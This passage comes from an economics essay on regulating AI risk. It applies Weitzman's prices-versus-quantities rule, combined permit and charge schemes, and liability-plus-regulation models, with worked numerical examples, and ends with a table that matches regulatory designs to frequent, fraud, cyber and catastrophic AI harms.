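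Developers have had to bear some losses themselves. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A developer that pays its own claims keeps its full incentive to prevent losses it can afford, whereas insurance might have weakened that incentive. But it lacks an outsider with money at stake who checks its safeguards.

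Specialist insurers have begun to supply such checks. They often set terms for AI policies by running simulations to see how frequently a system makes mistakes, which the Journal report calls a de facto audit. This is the closest the current market comes to tying premiums to safety. But the terms depend on test scores, which a developer could game as in any other evaluation, and the method works best for frequent errors. Bloomberg Law notes that some of the new policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude systems the customer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models. None of these reports describes a developer making a model safer to get a lower premium.

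David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover executives' personal liability if their company had reported a safety problem internally. That would give executives a strong reason to fix problems they knew about, but also a reason to prefer that nobody wrote them down.

Better data would help insurers set premiums. EconoFact reports that insurers lack reliable records of AI incidents to predict losses from, and one of Allen's proposals is an incident database at NIST. With a few years of records, an insurer could probably charge a developer less for a chatbot that rarely defames anyone. The records would help much less in pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

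## When is a fixed limit better than a price?

A tax, an insurance premium or a damages award puts a price on risk, and for a catastrophe that has never happened, that price is largely a guess. A fixed limit depends on guesses too. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) asks whether a price or a fixed limit does less damage when the regulator misjudges firms' costs. His answer comes from a model, as do other economists' proposals for combining the two, and there is no evidence yet of how AI developers would respond to a price, a limit or a combination.

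### Weitzman's rule

A regulator with full knowledge could reach the same level of safety by ordering it or by setting the right price, as the pass mark and the charge did in the earlier model. Weitzman adds that finding the right price takes exactly the same information as finding the right quantity. The choice matters when costs turn out higher or lower than the regulator expected and the rule stays in force anyway. A limit then keeps safety where the regulator set it, while a price leads the developer to do less when safety is expensive and more when it is cheap.

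Weitzman's formula gives the average difference:

advantage of a price over a limit = σ²(c − b) ÷ (2c²)

Here c is the slope of marginal cost, or how fast the cost of another unit of safety rises as safety increases, and b is the slope of marginal benefit, or how fast the harm prevented by another unit falls. The variance of the gap between actual and expected marginal cost, σ², measures the regulator's uncertainty about costs.

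When c = 2, the price is better by σ²/8 if b = 1, and the limit is better by σ²/2 if b = 6. Greater uncertainty increases the loss from making the wrong choice but doesn't change which choice is wrong.

An invented example shows where these results come from. The regulator expects 10 units of safety to be best, because at that level another unit would cost the developer $20 million and prevent $20 million of harm to outsiders. Every unit actually costs either $4 million more or $4 million less than expected, and the two are equally likely, so σ² is 16. The regulator has set either a limit of 10 units or a charge of $20 million for each unit of safety the developer leaves out.

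| | b = 1 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best level of safety if costs are high | 8.67 | 9.5 |
| Best level of safety if costs are low | 11.33 | 10.5 |
| Developer's choice under the price, high or low costs | 8 or 12 | 8 or 12 |
| Developer's choice under the limit | 10 | 10 |
| Average loss under the price ($ million) | 0.67 | 9 |
| Average loss under the limit ($ million) | 2.67 | 1 |

When costs are high, a developer facing a price cuts safety from 10 units to 8 and saves $44 million. The cut is worthwhile if b = 1, because outsiders suffer $42 million of extra harm, but not if b = 6, because they suffer $52 million. The more steeply harm rises as safety falls, the less a developer should cut safety when it becomes expensive, and a fixed limit prevents the cut.

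Weitzman's extreme case is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would get the flying done by whoever could do it most cheaply, but too few planes might turn up, which would be a disaster, so it is better to order the flights. The earlier model is at the other extreme, because each unit of risk did the same $60 million of harm. That makes b zero, so the right price is the same whatever safety costs.

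Weitzman thinks a price can be a disastrous choice more often than a limit can. If c is close to zero, for example, a small error in the price puts the developer far above or below the target. The regulator may also be unsure how strongly developers respond to a price. With b = 1, the price loses all its advantage over a limit if the standard deviation of that response is as large as its average.

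A price works better when there are many firms, because those with low costs do more, those with high costs do less, and their errors partly cancel out. If n similar firms have unrelated costs, b ÷ n replaces b in the formula. In the steep case, where the limit had an advantage of σ²/2, five such firms would give the price an advantage of σ²/10. But frontier developers use similar methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit again has the advantage, by σ²/5. The errors also cancel only if harm depends on the developers' combined safety. If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, extra care by the other four doesn't make up for it.

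The basic formula also assumes that costs and harm vary independently. A more capable AI model might be both harder to make safe and more dangerous if it isn't, and a price would then let the developer do less safety work when that work prevents the most harm. In the example with b = 1, suppose each unit of safety prevents $2 million more harm when costs are high and $2 million less when they are low. The price then goes from $2 million better than the limit to $2 million worse.

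### Does catastrophic harm have a tipping point?

Harm from AI could plausibly rise steeply past some point. A model's help with a weapon may do no damage until it is enough for a group to succeed. Network defences may hold until attackers find flaws faster than anyone can fix them. Weitzman mentions a similar case, the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack. If AI risk has such a point, b is large near it and a limit is better by his rule.

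But nobody knows where the tipping point is, so the regulator may set the limit in the wrong place. Suppose a catastrophe happens if safety is below some level on a 100-point scale, and the regulator thinks that level is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 80. Each extra point of safety in that range cuts the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. Although the tipping point still exists, expected harm falls in a straight line across the range, which makes b zero and favours a price.

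A fixed limit can become the better choice again if the harm is large enough. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, each point between 60 and 80 prevents $5 billion of expected harm, probably far more than it costs the developer. The best level is then 80, where the value of another point drops from $5 billion to nothing. If the price were based on the expected cost of reaching 80, a developer with high costs would stop short of it, while a price of $5 billion a point would push developers well past it for no benefit. A limit of 80 avoids both errors.

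So the regulator needs to know where the danger ends, but not exactly where it begins. If the range really runs from 60 to 95, a limit of 80 leaves a 43% chance of catastrophe. A price wouldn't solve this, because setting a price would require the same knowledge.

Not knowing how bad AI could be is also, by itself, a poor reason to prefer either a limit or a price. Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, compare taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights, and find that all three do equally well on average when only the damage is uncertain. When costs are uncertain too, uncertainty about damage affects the choice if it changes the slope of expected harm, as in the example above.

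### When nobody can measure the safety level

Weitzman's model assumes that the regulator can observe the quantity it controls. That assumption fails for AI safety, whether the regulator uses a price or a limit. A regulator can't charge for units it can't count, and a limit on a test score doesn't fix the level of safety. In the model, a limit's main advantage is certainty about the outcome, but a developer that has trained on the test questions can pass without reaching the level of safety the limit was meant to guarantee.

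Nobody can estimate the slopes b or c without a unit of safety. Weitzman also assumes that the uncertainty about costs is small and that it raises or lowers the cost of every unit by the same amount. New methods can change AI costs a lot, and by different amounts at different levels of safety. Watson and Ridker (1984), in *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty*, replace similar assumptions about pollution with curved cost and damage functions estimated from data, but there are no comparable data for AI.

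A limit can still be better than a price when measurement is poor. In a footnote, Weitzman says a price may be at a great disadvantage when a pass-or-fail test is cheap but continuous measurement is difficult. His example is open-pit mining, where it is hard to record how much pollutant seeps into the ground but fairly easy to enforce the use of anti-pollution equipment. Similarly, an inspector could confirm that a developer stores its model on isolated computers without being able to estimate the chance of theft. Such requirements help only if the equipment or precaution reduces the risk.

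Montero (2005), in *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions*, studies a regulator that can see each firm's pollution-control technology but not its emissions or output. In some cases, a uniform standard leads to lower emissions than tradable permits. Suppose one plant runs for 2,000 hours a year and another for 8,000, and the regulator gives the same credit for a filter at either. If the busier plant pays the other to install the filter, it removes only a quarter as much pollution as it would have at the busier plant. A market that gave the same credit for monitoring misuse of a rarely used AI model as of a popular one would have the same flaw. Even so, Montero finds that the best combination of permits and standards is often permits alone and almost never standards alone, so imperfect measurement doesn't by itself show that a fixed limit is better.

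Sometimes a regulator can see the total harm but not who caused it. *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1985) designs incentives for pollution that is hard to monitor at its source, and later schemes base each firm's fee on total emissions. If five AI developers each had to pay for all AI-assisted fraud, any developer that prevented $1 million of it would save $1 million, and nobody would have to trace individual cases. But the government would collect five times the harm, and a developer with no part in the fraud would pay as much as the one most responsible.

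### A minimum with a charge on the remaining risk

Weitzman compared one price with one limit because both are simple, and acknowledged that there was no good theoretical reason to stop there. A regulator can combine them. With the figures from the steep case, where b = 6, it would work like this:

1. The regulator sets a minimum of 9.5 units of safety and bars deployment below it.
2. It also charges $17 million for each unit of risk that remains.
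3. If costs are high, another unit at the minimum would cost the developer $23 million, so it stays at 9.5.
4. If costs are low, the developer continues to 10.5, where the next unit would cost $17 million.

Those are the best levels in the table, so the combination removes the whole loss in both cases. Past the minimum, the developer gains $17 million from one more unit of safety. With more than two possible costs, the combination couldn't remove the whole loss in every case, but a well-chosen one would still do at least as well as either part alone, because the regulator could always set the charge or the minimum to zero.

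A charge that rises as safety falls would achieve the same result without a minimum. In the steep case, the regulator could charge $14 million per unit at a safety level of 11, $20 million at 10 and $26 million at 9, matching the harm at each level. The developer would then choose 9.5 or 10.5 on its own, and the regulator wouldn't need to know the developer's costs. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010) explain in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* that this gives the ideal result for a single firm. When several different firms face the same rising schedule, some pay more than others for their last unit of pollution, so the total cost of cutting pollution is higher than necessary.

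### Permits with a ceiling and a floor

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, combine tradable permits with two fixed prices. Applied to AI risk, their scheme would have these steps:

1. The regulator issues permits for a total amount of risk, and developers trade them.
2. A developer whose risk exceeds its permits pays a fixed penalty for each unit of excess. Nobody would pay more than this for a permit, so the penalty sets a price ceiling.
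3. A developer with spare permits can collect a fixed subsidy for each one. Nobody would sell for less, so the subsidy sets a floor.

One more unit of safety earns the developer the market price of a permit, which stays between the floor and the ceiling. In the steep case, the regulator could issue permits for 10 units of safety, with a penalty of $23 million per unit and a subsidy of $17 million per unit. If costs are high, the developer stops at 9.5 units and pays the penalty on the missing half unit. If costs are low, it reaches 10.5 units and collects the subsidy on the extra half unit. Kennedy and colleagues quote Roberts and Spence, who write that each instrument "can protect against the failings of the other".

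A price floor would have helped Europe's carbon market when its early permits lost their value. A price ceiling is riskier for AI because it lets developers exceed the limit by paying. That makes sense if a little extra risk does a little extra harm, but it defeats the purpose if going slightly over the limit could cause a catastrophe. In that case the regulator should keep the floor and drop the ceiling. *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading* (2009) describes a pure tax and pure permit trading as special cases of the combined scheme, so a regulator can adjust the scheme to rely more on the tax or the permits, whichever it trusts more.

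Trading may be a mistake if one kind of safety can't replace another. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that when the benefits of two regulated goods are independent, or each makes the other more valuable, tradable limits are never the most efficient choice. Protection against cyberattacks probably doesn't reduce the harm from a biological weapon, so a regulator shouldn't let developers trade one for the other.

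Kennedy and colleagues note that governments rarely use the more elaborate schemes that economists propose. To set the penalty, the subsidy and the number of permits, a regulator generally needs to know how costs vary among firms. It still has to measure each firm's pollution, or in this case each developer's risk.

### Safety rules together with liability

Liability can give firms a reason to exceed a minimum standard without the regulator having to set a price. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983, the working version of a 1984 article), Shavell assumes that firms know how much harm they could do but the regulator knows only the range. A uniform standard is therefore too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Under liability, the more dangerous firms take more care, but not enough if victims might not sue or the firm couldn't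 pay.

In Shavell's numerical example, an accident at a given firm would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without liability, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. With liability, the best standard depends on how well liability works:

| What each firm owns | Chance that a victim sues | Best standard alongside liability | Firms that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|
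| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All |

In the first two rows, the regulator can lower the standard because the more dangerous firms exceed it anyway to reduce what they expect to pay in damages. In the last row, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so it adds nothing. A developer facing claims for chatbot errors may be like the firms in the first row. A developer that could cause a catastrophe costing many times its assets is like those in the last, so the regulator has to rely on the safety rule alone.

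In an extension of the model, the regulator also knows something about the danger that firms don't, so a standard can correct for firms that underestimate the risk. Government evaluators with access to secret intelligence about attackers might have such knowledge, though developers will usually know more about their own models.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives another reason to combine liability with regulation. Under a negligence rule, a firm may not know how much care a court will demand. It may take too little care if it is very unsure, and too much if it is only slightly unsure.

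The liability example shows how a minimum can help. Suppose the AI agent's developer thinks there is a 70% chance that a court would demand no special care, a 20% chance that it would demand testing and monitoring, and a 10% chance that it would also demand an outside audit. Taking no care costs the developer $3 million on average, and testing and monitoring cost it $4.2 million, so it takes no care. If the regulator then requires testing, that rules out the most lenient standard, and the developer puts the chances of the other two at 67% and 33%. Testing alone would now cost it $7 million on average, including $5 million in expected damages, while testing and monitoring would cost $4.7 million, so it does both.

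The rule required only testing, yet the developer took the best level of care. Kolstad and colleagues therefore conclude that a minimum used alongside negligence liability should generally be lower than the level of care the regulator wants. They also find that the minimum does harm if uncertainty had already made the firm too careful, and that regulation should be used alone where lawsuits can't succeed. In a comment on the published article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) add a mild assumption that they think the argument needs.

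The result assumes that the regulatory minimum makes developers think stricter court standards are more likely. If the developer instead expected courts to accept the minimum as reasonable care, it would stop at testing and pay $2 million. California's new law on AI audits leaves open whether compliance counts as reasonable care.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, complying with a safety standard should sometimes protect a firm from lawsuits entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalties. This could bring to market useful AI products that firms would otherwise withhold for fear of lawsuits. As with Ball's certificates, though, full protection would give firms less reason to exceed the standard.

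| Combined design | What a developer past the minimum gains from one more unit of safety |
|---|---|
| Minimum with a charge on remaining risk | The charge on one unit |
| Permits with a ceiling and a floor | The permit price, which can't fall below the floor or rise above the ceiling |
| Minimum with strict liability | The fall in the compensation it expects to pay, given its assets and the chance of a suit |
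| Minimum with negligence | A smaller chance of a court finding it careless, and less harm to pay for if that happens; nothing once it is sure the court would accept its care |
| Minimum that replaces liability | Nothing |

### Which design suits which AI risk?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) bases the choice between liability and regulation on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. The answers differ among AI risks, so one instrument is unlikely to suit them all. The table adds Weitzman's question about how steeply harm rises. Its entries are judgements based on economic models and experience in other industries.

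| Risk | Can anyone measure it? | Can the developer pay? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Design that follows | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small harms, such as wrong advice about a refund | Yes, from complaints and samples of answers | Yes | Mostly, with money | Strict liability, or a charge per incident | Victims can combine claims, or a regulator collects for them |
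| Misuse with measurable incidents, such as fraud | Partly; investigators can count cases but may not trace them to a model | Usually | Partly | A minimum, plus a charge or liability for the remaining harm | Someone other than the developer counts the incidents |
| Severe cyber harm, such as an attack on hospitals | Ability, by testing; expected harm only roughly | A large developer can pay for many attacks, but not the worst | Systems yes, injuries no | Minimum safeguards, with liability and compulsory insurance | Tests predict real attacks, and insurers can check safeguards |
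| Irreversible catastrophe | No; there is no record to learn from | No | No | A limit on deployment, set with a wide margin | The regulator can find a level that is safe enough and check that developers meet it |

For small harms, the thousandth wrong answer does about as much damage as the first, so b is close to zero and a price works well. A developer can pay for the mistakes that aren't worth preventing and fix the rest. A strict limit on errors would bring little benefit and might keep a useful product off the market.

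Fraud is similar, but a developer with few assets might prefer to ignore the charge and go out of business if billed. The minimum guards against that. A charge per reported incident gives the developer a reason to discourage reports, so it matters who counts the incidents. Banks and police forces have less reason than the developer to hide fraud from the regulator.

Severe cyber harm is the case where it is hardest to choose between a limit and a charge. If harm rises steadily as more attackers get access to a model, a charge could work in principle. But the estimates of cybercrime losses discussed earlier vary so widely that a charge based on them could be several times too high or too low. If one flaw in widely used software let attackers disable hundreds of hospitals at once, harm would rise steeply and the case for a limit would be stronger. Minimum safeguards make sense in both cases.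 Liability is still worth keeping because a large developer could pay for the damage from most attacks, though not for a global catastrophe.

The margin has to be wide because the regulator would have no chance to correct the limit after a catastrophe. The two-stage release described earlier can reduce the uncertainty first, but only if the tests can't cause the harm. A developer would therefore have to test the model in isolation before letting even a small share of the public use it. If nobody can say what level of safety would be enough, Weitzman's rule gives no answer, and the government has to use other grounds to decide how much risk to accept.

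A frontier model can carry all four risks, and rules for one can affect work on another. Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers to spare, and each could save it $2 million a year in charges for fraud. If work on catastrophic risk beyond the required minimum saves it nothing, the developer will assign all ten to fraud. A price on the measurable harms can draw effort away from the unmeasurable ones, so the regulator would need to make the catastrophe limit strict enough to be adequate even if developers do only what it requires.
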